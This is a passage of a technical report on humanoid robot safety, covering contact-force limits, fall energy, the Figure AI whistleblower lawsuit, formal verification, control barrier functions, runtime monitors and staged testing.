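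For a humanoid of average height (163 cm), the zone is 3.26 m across, so nobody could walk past one in the middle of a three-metre-wide room without entering the zone. Even this zone may be too small, because a robot that falls with its arms stretched out, or while holding a tote, can hit someone further away than its own height.

If people must also be outside the fall zone by the time the robot has stopped, the robot's height must be added to the stopping distance. With the Siemens stopping time, an average humanoid would have to detect a person about 3.5 m away, or 4.4 m if the robot was approaching at 0.5 m/s and the stop message was lost. A wide warehouse aisle with good sightlines can provide that much room, but a flat usually cannot, so a legged robot that moves around people at home will have to rely mainly on limiting the harm from contact.

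### Limits on contact

The usual contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a document on collaborative robots that is now part of ISO 10218:2025. It distinguishes *transient* contact, such as a bump, where the body part can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, where the robot can clamp the body part against something such as a wall. People tolerate a short bump better than steady pressure, so for most of the body the transient limit is twice the quasi-static one.

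| Body region | Clamping limit | Brief-contact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No contact allowed |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No contact allowed |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 newtons (N) is about the weight of a 14 kg object. The clamping figures for the head do not mean that a robot may press on it. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that measures such limits, says impacts to the head and neck are "currently not allowed".

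The document also limits pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat panel at the same force. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, the pressure limits apply to semi-sharp surfaces and the force limits to blunt ones. A robot must stay within whichever limit it would reach first.

The pressure limits come from tests in which researchers at the University of Mainz measured when pinching began to hurt 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body. They used a small plunger with an angular tip, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The force limits come from published literature, and the Fraunhofer slides label them as not verified. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that better data were hard to find because few studies had tested volunteers, and experiments on cadavers or animals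 often used loads severe enough to kill.

Fraunhofer and DGUV have since tested more than 100 people with a swinging pendulum and a device that presses on the skin. The resulting DGUV report gives calculated force and pressure limits for all 29 places on the body and calls them "promising successors" to the old limits. The new test data are a better basis for limits on brief impacts than the Mainz experiment, which involved only slow pinching.

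Both sets of limits mark where pain starts. Injury usually takes more force, so a robot that slightly exceeds a limit will not necessarily injure anyone. The size of the margin between pain and injury is uncertain, partly because researchers cannot ethically test volunteers to the point of injury.

To check a robot's contact forces, a tester puts a measuring device where the person would be and lets the robot hit it. A spring in the device imitates the stiffness of the body part, because the same blow produces more force against a stiff forehead than against a soft belly. A sensor records the force over time, and a pressure-sensitive film shows where the load is concentrated. The tester compares the peak force in the first half second with the brief-contact limit, and the force remaining after that with the clamping limit. Few testers own devices with many different stiffnesses, so DGUV publishes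 a conversion table based on measurements for 24 body locations.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple model for converting a force limit into a speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them:

F = v × √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

Here *F* is the peak force, *v* the speed at impact, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m₁* and *m₂* the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For the chest, the document uses a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. A robot arm with a moving mass of 4 kg reaches the 280 N limit at about 0.93 m/s. A 66 kg humanoid that walks into someone reaches the limit at 0.35 m/s if its whole body moves as one rigid mass.

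China's new motion standard sets a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, an average humanoid in this model would press on the chest with about 395 N, 41% more than the force limit. A real robot might produce less force because its joints and covers give way a little. The comparison still suggests that a seemingly gentle walking speed can be too fast for unplanned contact, so makers should measure the force instead of relying on a general speed limit.

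### What the limits leave out

*Whole-body contact.* The contact limits are for robot arms on stable bases. According to Prather and Keller's report, it is "completely unknown" which limits would suit a humanoid, whose contact surfaces and distribution of forces are more complicated. A humanoid might press someone against a wall with its chest, knee and forearm at once. Each contact could stay below its limit, and the person could still be unable to breathe freely or get out.

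*Accidental contact with bystanders.* Force limiting is for planned work in which a person and a robot share a task. The same report warns against assuming that the force limits are valid everywhere a mobile robot can go. A worker may expect a light touch on the hand, but a visitor whom the robot hits from behind at the top of a staircase could suffer a serious fall even if the contact force was well within the limits.

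*Falls.* If an average humanoid's centre of mass starts about 0.8 m above the floor, a fall releases roughly

66 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 520 J

of energy. In the two-mass model, a chest at the brief-contact limit absorbs only about 1.6 J, so the fall releases more than 300 times as much. The person would not absorb all of it, since the floor and the robot's joints would take a share. But a robot that topples stiffly like a pole hits the floor with its head moving at almost 7 m/s, about 20 times the walking speed at which it would reach the chest limit. The force limits in the arms do nothing about this, because gravity supplies the energy.

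The robot may also come to rest on the person. If half its weight rests on the person's chest, the force is about 324 N, more than twice the clamping limit for the chest, and it lasts until the robot gets up or someone lifts it off. A robot without power cannot get up, so the maker needs to tell rescuers how to move it.

*Children and frail people.* The limits are for workers. The pain thresholds of adult volunteers do not show what force would break an 85-year-old's wrist or tear thin skin. When an average humanoid's arms hang, its hands swing at roughly the height of a toddler's head, where the document allows no impact. The limits for an adult's thigh are therefore not enough for a home robot, even if its hand is at thigh height.

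*Held objects.* A robot that limits its contact force can still injure someone with an object it holds. In a talk covered by Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the arm maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife could be an acceptable collaborative application. The tip of a knife can cut skin at a small fraction of 140 N, and a pan of hot oil can injure someone without any force. The risk assessment has to cover the robot and the object together, so a home robot needs a list of objects it may not carry near people.

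ISO is drafting a broader document, *Safety of machinery*, on contact with moving machine parts in general. It sorts contacts into five groups, including sliding contacts that rub the skin. The draft could give humanoid makers a better starting point than rules for robot arms, but its limits cover the body only up to the shoulders, so makers would still have to prevent impacts to the head by some other means.

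### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure denies the claims.

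The complaint alleges that in July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint's claims that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By Gruendel's calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in its steel door.

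These test results are hard to interpret from press accounts of the complaint, which do not give the force in newtons, the body part or the measuring device. The pain threshold varies across the body, so "twenty times" could refer to quite different forces. A high maximum force does not in itself show that a robot is unsafe, since ordinary factory arms can also break bones but work safely behind fences.

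The allegations about people near the robots are therefore at least as important. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’ (2025)*, a blog article on the case, reports claims that the robots could not reliably sense people, and that employees stood close to them without the required barriers, training or dependable emergency stops. If that is true, Figure protected its staff with neither separation nor force limiting. The complaint also alleges that the company dropped work on certifying an emergency stop, and that it removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

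A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance", and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". According to the complaint, Figure attributed the dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, and had given Gruendel a raise only weeks earlier.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. A ruling might not settle how dangerous the robot was. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The court could therefore decide whether the dismissal was retaliation without deciding whether the impact measurements were correct. Figure has also replaced the 02 with the Figure 03, which would need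 its own tests.

### Light and soft, or strong and hard

Prather and Keller reported in 2025 that nearly all humanoids had shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. The exceptions were those made by 1X and Clone. Figure has since added soft materials and washable textiles to the Figure 03. Soft, light home robots are plausibly safer, but the benefit depends on the type of accident.

The table compares robots of three weights, using the two-mass model for walking collisions and ignoring padding. The 30 kg robot is hypothetical and as tall as the average humanoid.

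| | 30 kg home robot | 66 kg average humanoid | 129 kg Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed that reaches the chest limit | 0.43 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Energy released in a fall | about 240 J | about 520 J | about 1,100 J |
| Half its weight, resting on a person | 147 N | 324 N | 633 N |

Low weight helps most in a fall, where the energy and the load on a trapped person decrease in proportion to the robot's weight. It helps little when the robot walks into someone, because a standing person's chest also moves back. Even the light robot would slightly exceed the chest's clamping limit of 140 N if half its weight rested on the chest, and its fall would release about 150 times the energy that the chest absorbs at the brief-contact limit.

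Soft covers spread the force over a larger area and make the contact less stiff. In the model, a cover exactly as soft as the chest reduces the peak force on it by about 29%. The same cover would reduce the peak force on a forehead, which is much stiffer, by about 62%. These reductions apply only until the cover is fully compressed, after which the person hits whatever is underneath. Thin fabric over a metal frame may look soft but offer little protection in a fall.

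Speed can cancel out these advantages. 1X lists a hand speed of 8.0 m/s for NEO. If the hand and the moving part of the arm together act like a 1 kg mass, the model gives a speed limit of about 1.8 m/s for contact with the chest without padding. At 8.0 m/s the force would be more than four times the force limit, so even a light robot needs a reliable speed limit when people are near.

To lift a 23 kg tote, a robot has to push upwards with about 226 N, or 113 N per arm, while also holding up its arms and accelerating the load. Arms that strong can probably exceed the 140 N clamping limit for the chest or a hand. The robot then depends on a control function to limit the force, and an assessor has to ask how often that function might fail. If a home robot's motors are too weak to exceed the limit in any pose, its arms don't pose this hazard even when the software fails.

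The evidence for this comes from physics, pain measurements and laboratory tests, not from injury records. Sárosi's review lists compliant mechanisms, which give way under load, as a recent trend in physical safety research. No one appears to have published injury rates comparing soft and hard humanoids, and few robots have been in homes long enough to provide them. A maker can reasonably claim that a lighter, softer robot hits less hard under the same conditions, but should support the claim with force measurements for each body region and with tests in which the robot falls onto instrumented dummies, including child-sized ones.

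Some jobs people want home robots to do also require strength. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an older person out of bed, and note that this is beyond the current collaborative standard. Supporting even a third of a 70 kg person's weight takes about 230 N for several seconds, so the robot would exceed the clamping limit for the chest unless it spread the load over several parts of the body.

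## Verifying the control software and monitoring it at run time

A robot strong enough to injure someone relies on software to keep its speed and force within limits. Testers can observe the software doing this only in particular runs. *Formal verification* aims to prove mathematically that a system keeps a stated property in every possible run. The proof is about a model of the system, so it applies to the real robot only if the model matches the code and hardware, the property captures the actual danger, and people behave as the model assumes.

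*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2019) surveys the field and argues that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. One of its case studies is a humanoid, but the proof covers the library that passes messages between the robot's programs, not its walking. The short companion paper, *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), counts 33 uses of state-transition models, more than all other kinds of model combined. It also warns about the "last link" between model and code, because a programmer can implement a correct model incorrectly.

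### Checking a small mode controller

*Model checking*, the most common method in that survey, explores every state a model can reach and tests the property in each one. Take a simplified controller for two of the imaginary home humanoid's modes: working alone, with a hand speed of up to 1.0 m/s, and sharing a room, with up to 0.25 m/s. A minimal model needs three variables:

- *Person:* far, near or within reach
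- *Mode:* alone or sharing
- *Arm:* still, or moving at the top speed of the current mode

These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. At each step the person stays put or moves to a neighbouring zone, and the arm may start, continue or stop. If the arm is still, the controller picks the mode for the next step: "alone" if the person is far away, otherwise "sharing". If the arm is moving, the controller keeps the current mode so as not to interrupt the chore. The property to prove is

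always: not (person within reach, mode alone and arm moving)

In other words, the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s while a person is within reach. Starting with a distant person and a still arm, the model checker finds a violation after two steps and prints the path to it, called a *counterexample*:

| Step | Person | Mode | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Far | Alone | Still |
| 1 | Near | Alone | Moving |
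| 2 | Within reach | Alone | Moving |

The arm started just as the person came closer, and the controller did not check again until the movement ended. The fix is to make the controller choose the mode at every step, even during a movement. The model can then reach only 10 of the 12 states. The other two combine "within reach" with "alone", so the property holds.

This proof assumes that nobody moves from "far" to "within reach" in a single step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds and people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, the "near" zone must be at least 16 cm wide. A child who crawls out from under the table beside the robot violates the assumption. The proof also assumes that the arm slows down within one step and that the sensors always report the correct zone. If the model allows even one false "far" reading, the checker finds a new counterexample.

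Controllers quickly become hard to check as they grow, because each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Thirty such variables allow more than a billion states.

### Proofs about working robots

Many robots choose their actions with a *behaviour tree*, a branching diagram of checks and actions that the software runs through in every cycle. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that verifies such trees. The tool treats a whole pass through the tree as one transition, which let it verify one kind of property on a tree of 2,055 nodes in about two seconds. When the researchers modelled every node visit separately, verification exceeded its five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

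They also rebuilt a published behaviour tree for a drone and found an error much like the one in the mode controller. The drone should land when its battery is critical, but the tree could resume an unfinished action and skip the battery check. The drone's original developers missed this because their specification left out the battery requirement, not because their mathematics was faulty. In earlier work, Serbinowska and colleagues ran trees with verified properties on real underwater vehicles and quadcopters.

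*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes several other robots, including one that hands table legs to a person. It lets go only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. The most instructive case is a robot arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, proved some properties in advance and used runtime monitors, which are programs that check the robot while it works. On a physical testbed, the monitors caught faults that the team had introduced on purpose. The tests also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits.

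One way to make sure a proof applies to the software on the robot is to run the same model or code that was verified. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) turns a behavior tree into a formal model that engineers can check offline and then execute on the robot. Rashid's *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) does something similar for a safety monitor, using Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The monitor compares distance, speed and force with set limits, then lets the robot continue, slows it, stops it or triggers an emergency stop. Rashid proved that the monitor lets the robot continue only when it has classified the situation as safe, and that it never intervenes more severely than its policy requires.

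These guarantees are real but narrow, because the proof leaves the choice of limits to the user and assumes the sensor readings are correct. In one of the paper's scenarios, the monitor receives the input "human absent" and lets the robot continue, which is correct if the room is empty but dangerous if the detector has missed someone. Rashid has run the monitor on seven written scenarios but not yet on a robot.

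For certification, a proof has to be included in the safety case. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) automates this step by turning verification results into evidence for the matching claims. Its four case studies include a mail delivery robot and an underwater vehicle. An assessor can then trace a requirement to its proof, but still has to judge whether the requirements are complete.

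### Reachability analysis

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so a short list of zones describes them only roughly. *Reachability analysis* instead calculates a set that contains every condition the system could reach within a given time. If the set contains no forbidden condition, the system is safe for that time.

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.6 m from a person and approaching at 0.20 to 0.25 m/s, while the person may move towards or away from it at up to 1.6 m/s. After 0.2 seconds the gap must be between 0.23 and 0.88 m, so the analysis can guarantee no contact in that time. It cannot guarantee this for 0.4 seconds, because the hand could cover 0.10 m and the person 0.64 m, which together exceed the original gap. The robot therefore has to recalculate before the guarantee runs out.

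This is easy with one distance and two speeds. The Unitree G1 humanoid used by Sun and colleagues has 29 joints, each with a position and a speed. A grid with only ten values for each position and speed would have 10⁵⁸ cells, before counting the robot's balance or its contact with the floor. Other methods avoid such grids, but Sun and colleagues still consider exact calculation impractical for humanoids, so they trained a network to estimate whether a stop would succeed.

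### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* gives the robot a condition to check in each control cycle. If the condition always holds, the robot stays safe, so it does not need to calculate all its future states. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is a standard reference on the method.

The engineer first chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The *safe set* is therefore every state with h(x) ≥ 0. The robot may make only movements that satisfy

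dh/dt ≥ −a × h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. Even at the fastest permitted rate it shrinks exponentially and never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, and the condition becomes

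v ≤ a × (d − 0.5)

The table uses a = 0.5 per second. Its last column shows what happens if the sensor reports the person 0.3 m further away than they are.

| True distance | Permitted approach speed, exact sensor | Permitted approach speed, sensor reads 0.3 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.15 m/s |
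| 0.2 m | Must back away | 0 |

With the faulty reading, the robot is still approaching at 0.15 m/s when it crosses the 0.5 m limit, and may get as close as 0.2 m. The mathematics is still correct, but its guarantee now applies only to the measured distance, not the actual distance to the person.

If the sensor's error never exceeds 0.3 m, the engineer can restore the guarantee by adding 0.3 m to the 0.5 m limit, so that the robot stops approaching at a measured 0.8 m. This margin reduces the robot's working space. When the sensor underestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the robot stops 1.1 m away, too far to hand anyone a cup. No margin can restore the guarantee if the sensor fails to detect the person.

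If a person may approach at 1.6 m/s, the condition tightens to v ≤ a × (d − 0.5) − 1.6, and the robot may not move towards them at all unless they are more than 3.7 m away. If they are closer, it must retreat, which may be impossible in a kitchen. A proof therefore has to assume limits on how people move. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) assumes a maximum acceleration for the human and derives how strongly the robot must be able to accelerate to keep its distance. The guarantee does not cover a person who accelerates faster than that. For robots that work close to people, it is more realistic to prove that the robot will have stopped before contact, even if the person then walks into it.

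In this example, a robot that is at the permitted limit and approaching at 0.5 m/s has to slow down at only 0.25 m/s². A larger constant a lets the robot approach faster but makes it brake harder near the person, and a biped may fall when it brakes that hard.

### Barrier filters on humanoids

Engineers usually apply barrier functions through a *safety filter*. The main controller or a remote operator proposes a movement, and the filter passes it on unchanged if it meets the conditions. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest movement that does.

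*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* reports the most detailed recent hardware trial, which used a remote-controlled G1 and two neighbouring switches. The filter kept a tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 cm from the switch the operator had not selected. In each control cycle, nominally 50 times a second, it let the gap beyond those 5 cm shrink by at most 35%. It handled 76 conditions at once, 48 on distances and 28 on arm joint limits.

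The operator completed twelve rounds from two standing positions. In each round, the operator first tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately steered towards the other one. The robot operated the target in ten rounds; in the other two, the operator had changed the target and the tool could not reach it properly. The tool never touched the wrong switch, and in eleven rounds the arm returned automatically to its starting position at the 5 cm boundary. In the remaining round, the tool moved past the edge of the modelled switch and the filter could no longer calculate a safe direction. The arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened.

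The smallest recorded gap was 49 mm, just inside the boundary, because the arm lags slightly behind its commands. This gap was measured in the robot's own model of the scene, which it built from camera images before the rounds began, so it cannot reveal errors in that model. Nothing in the scene moved, the switches carried no electricity, and a separate policy kept the robot balanced while it stood still. The trial supports using such a filter near fixed equipment, but it is weak evidence about people, who move. As with the twelve emergency stops in the Siemens cell, twelve successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

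Several conditions can also conflict. In a simulated version with a push button, the researchers added rules about which finger could touch the button and in which direction it could move. With the complete filter, all nine runs finished safely, compared with five of nine without a filter. When they removed the rules that kept the finger centred, the filter found no permitted movement for more than 900 cycles in each of two runs, and the arm held still. A biped that is losing its balance cannot wait as the arm did, so its designer has to decide in advance which condition to relax.

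Other humanoid teams have worked on parts of this problem. Sun and colleagues cite p-SSA (2025) as an example of multi-constraint safe control. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* compares several methods and reports that p-SSA filtered live remote-control commands to a G1, but located obstacles with an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of the robot's own sensors. ConstrainedMimic (2026) added constraints to already trained movement policies on a G1, in simulation and on hardware, but assumed that the shape of the surroundings was known. RECAL (2026) used the robot's own view to adjust whole-body movements on a Digit V3, but its live remote control covered only walking. None of this work proves that a humanoid can walk and work among moving people without hitting them.

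### Why large learned policies resist proof

Many new robots run a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. No current method can prove that such a model is safe as a whole.

Small networks can sometimes be checked on every possible input. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a simulated drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Each network received four whole numbers, giving the drone's position and its goal, so there were only 10,000 possible inputs. The tool calculated each network's output for every input and proved that neither would steer the drone into an obstacle. It also found that the network with 99.95% accuracy could leave the drone stuck short of its goal for ever, a fault that was not evident from the accuracy score.

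The same approach fails with a camera. The number of possible colour images at 640 × 360 pixels, a modest size for a robot, has about 1.7 million digits. Verification tools help by reasoning about whole groups of inputs at once, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) found that many handle only small or medium-sized networks of a simple type. Current robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which are much harder to analyse, and work on verifying these has only begun.

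Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Nobody can write a formula that picks out every image containing a crouching worker, so "never move towards a person" has no exact meaning for a network whose only input is pixels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and time, whereas the policy works with pixels and internal values that have no agreed meaning. They suggest letting AI models draft specifications and proofs for an independent program to check. This could save a great deal of labour, but the program can only confirm that a proof matches its specification, so a person still has to decide whether the specification describes the danger.

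### A simple controller to take over

Engineers can instead leave the policy unverified and limit what it can do. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the *Simplex* design, in which a high-performance controller normally operates the system and a verified baseline controller takes over when safety is at risk. A runtime monitor triggers the switch. *Runtime assurance* is the general term for this and related designs, such as safety filters.

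A switch is valid only under certain conditions:

- The fallback controller can bring the robot to a minimum-risk condition from its present state.
- It will still be able to do so after the next check and the switching delay, whatever the policy does in the meantime.
- It does not depend on the sensor, computer or motor whose failure triggered the switch.
- The policy regains control only once the robot is well clear of danger, so that the two controllers do not keep trading places.

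Designers can easily underestimate the second condition. A wheeled robot that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop. If checking and switching take 0.2 seconds, it covers another 0.2 m first. If the policy accelerates the robot at 1 m/s² during that time, the robot starts braking at 1.2 m/s and the total rises to 0.94 m, so a monitor that waits until only 0.5 m is left would switch much too late.

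The fallback controller also limits the policy, because the robot may go only where the fallback can return it to safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, loosen this limit for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and calculating at run time which conditions each can handle. Their design stayed safe with injected faults and with a controller that had learned by imitating examples. They also note that safety filters can cause *chattering*, rapid switching between corrections, which is a particular problem for legged robots.

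Humanoids lack the verified fallback controller that a Simplex design needs. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues had one for their G1 robots. A biped with a Simplex design therefore switches from one unproven controller to another. The second may still be simpler and better tested, which is useful, but an assessor should not treat it as verified. A wheeled base that is stable without power can use a brake as its fallback.

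Researchers have begun to put filters around vision-language-action models, mostly on robot arms. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) treats the policy as a black box and keeps the robot's hand clear of surrounding objects. If the filter finds no safe movement, it triggers an emergency stop, which is an acceptable last resort for an arm but not for a biped in mid-step. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that each correction can push the robot into a situation its training examples did not cover, where the policy may behave worse. The paper's remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations. Testers should therefore run the policy and filter together, since a policy that performs well alone may perform worse when the filter corrects it.

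### When the monitor cannot see the danger

All these monitors need the positions of people and objects, which increasingly come from another neural network. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model names the hazard, a second model finds it in the image, and the filter keeps the whole arm away from it. If the first model names a hot pan but misses a child's hand, the filter will keep the arm away from the pan but not the hand. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) makes the filter itself a learned model that accepts rules in ordinary language. This makes the filter more flexible, but it is no longer the small, checkable monitor that justified the Simplex design.

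The main weakness of runtime assurance for robots among people is that a proof about the monitor moves the uncertainty from the policy to perception without eliminating it. The uncertainty is easier to measure there, and engineers have three main ways to reduce it, each with drawbacks.

*Redundant sensors* help if they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as a person hidden behind a shelf, both miss about once in 10,000. The second sensor also adds weight, power use and calibration work. If either sensor can stop the robot and each raises a false alarm every 50 hours, the robot stops needlessly every 25 hours.

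In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues for replacing expensive safety-rated sensors with arrays of cheap, varied ones and having engineers validate the system as a whole. Sharif co-runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, and the article gives no cost figures. The approach is technically reasonable, but it shifts much of the expense from buying parts to proving that the sensors do not fail together.

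*Conformal prediction* puts a statistical bound on a detector's error. The maker compares the detector's distance estimates with the true distances in a set of calibration scenes. With 999 scenes, a new error will be no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error at least 99% of the time. If that bound is 0.3 m, the engineer can use it as the extra margin in the barrier function. Zheng and colleagues suggest including such bounds in the specification that connects perception to the rest of the system, and letting the detector report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. A conservative monitor would then act as if a person were there.

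The guarantee holds only if the robot's later surroundings resemble the calibration scenes, so a bound calibrated in bright show flats may not hold in a dark hallway. A 99% guarantee is also far too low for a safety function. The maker would need about ten million independent calibration scenes with known true distances to bound the error in all but one encounter in ten million, which is roughly what the earlier calculation for PL d required. Conformal prediction is therefore more useful for setting everyday margins than for meeting a performance level. Strawn and Sokol see statistical guarantees as a possible tool for certification, but a regulator would have to require the calibration data along with the percentage.

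*Safety-rated sensors outside the robot* do not rely on learned perception. The light curtain in the Siemens cell detects an interrupted beam without a neural network, and engineers can calculate its failure rate. Such sensors require a fixed installation and a reliable link to the robot, and the robot must stay within the area they cover. A light curtain also cannot distinguish a worker from a trolley, so it stops the robot for both. In a home, a safety-rated switch on the laundry-room door could end the working-alone mode when the door opens. The switch would need wiring and regular checks, and it would not detect a child who was already in the room when the door closed.

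## Testing in the laboratory, in simulation and in the field

Tests check the assumptions behind proofs about a robot's software and reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a specification. Faults are cheaper and safer to find early, so a sensible programme starts by testing single parts on a bench and brings in untrained people last.

The stop conditions in the table are examples. A maker should write down its own conditions before each stage starts, because a team that has spent years on a robot can easily explain away a bad result. After a stop, the maker corrects the fault and repeats every earlier stage whose results the correction could change.

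| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | What would stop the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Sensors, motors, brakes and stop functions meet their specifications | How the parts behave together | A late stop, or a sensor that misses a child-sized test piece |
| Standard tasks | The robot can do basic jobs, and how it compares with others | Other jobs and surroundings | A fall at a permitted speed and load |
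| Disturbance tests | How hard a push or how rough a floor the robot can take | Combinations that nobody tried | A fall below the promised limit, or onto a dummy |
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator models badly | Predictions that disagree with real trials |
| Supervised pilot | Common problems at real sites, and how people react | Rare accidents | Any harmful contact, or more interventions than planned |
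| Wider release | Rarer problems, and differences between sites | Accidents too rare for the fleet's hours | A serious injury, or a near miss that the risk assessment did not foresee |

### Testing the parts

Testers use objects that stand in for people to check whether a robot can detect a person, so that nobody has to walk in front of an unproven machine. The standard for one class of laser scanner requires some of these test pieces to have a black covering that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. But existing pieces imitate adults' legs and leave out children and walking aids, as Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026). Their study followed three commercial robots in German public places from 2023 to 2025: a litter collector in a park, a floor sweeper in a pedestrian underpass and a talking robot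 in a library.

For the park, the team made test pieces to represent a standing five-year-old, a squatting one, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. The grill leg was a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick. The litter robot's camera detected the objects in most trials but missed the grill leg. This endangers people because a robot that knocks over a lit grill scatters embers.

The robot's camera was not safety-rated, so protection in a collision depended on its bumper. The testers drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 m/s, its target speed in autonomous mode. Under remote control it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force, a danger that tests of the autonomous mode alone would have missed.

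### Standard tasks and pushes

Once the parts work, testers can evaluate the whole robot on tasks that other laboratories can repeat. The stability chapter of Prather and Keller's IEEE report outlines six tests for a humanoid that picks up, carries and puts down loads in a factory.

| Test | What the robot does | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while testers push and pull it | Largest force or torque it withstands, sway angle, recovery time |
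| Walking | Crosses flat, sloping and uneven ground with obstacles | Speed, variation in its steps, stumbles and falls, energy use |
| Load carrying | Stands and moves with loads of different weight, size and balance | Largest load, stability margin, tasks completed, falls |
| Manipulation | Picks, places and assembles objects while resisting the forces involved | Accuracy, time, stability margin, force limits |
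| Fall recovery | Reaches a safe state, such as standing or curled up, after testers unbalance it | Success rate, recovery time, impact forces, final pose |
| Human contact | Hands over an object or guides a person | Force limits, stability margin, ratings of comfort and safety |

The group sets no pass marks, because these should depend on the job. A humanoid in a public place may need to withstand harder pushes than one in a factory, but its hands can be less precise. All six tests measure whether a robot can do something, whereas benchmarks of harmful instructions measure whether it refuses to follow them.

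The largest force a robot can withstand is an incomplete measure of its balance, because the duration of the push matters too. A 66 kg humanoid might stand with its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor and 10 cm behind its toes. In the simplified model that gives the capture point, it can absorb a push from behind without stepping only if the push leaves it moving at less than 0.35 m/s, which corresponds to an impulse (force multiplied by time) of about 23 newton-seconds. A push of 230 N that lasts 0.1 seconds is just within the limit, but if it lasts twice as long the robot has to step or fall. A useful test report would therefore give the duration, the point of contact and the robot's pose as well as the force.

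Engineers have traditionally tested the balance of legged robots with shoves and kicks, which nobody can repeat exactly. The standards organisation ASTM International is trying to develop a repeatable method. In its announcement of the project, ASTM (2023) quoted member Bowen Weng, who hoped to make robots safe enough "to interact with humans in commercial and industrial environments". Progress has been slow. *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (ASTM, 2023) gives a start date of 22 June 2023 but lists no ballot, and ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists only this proposal and no active standard.

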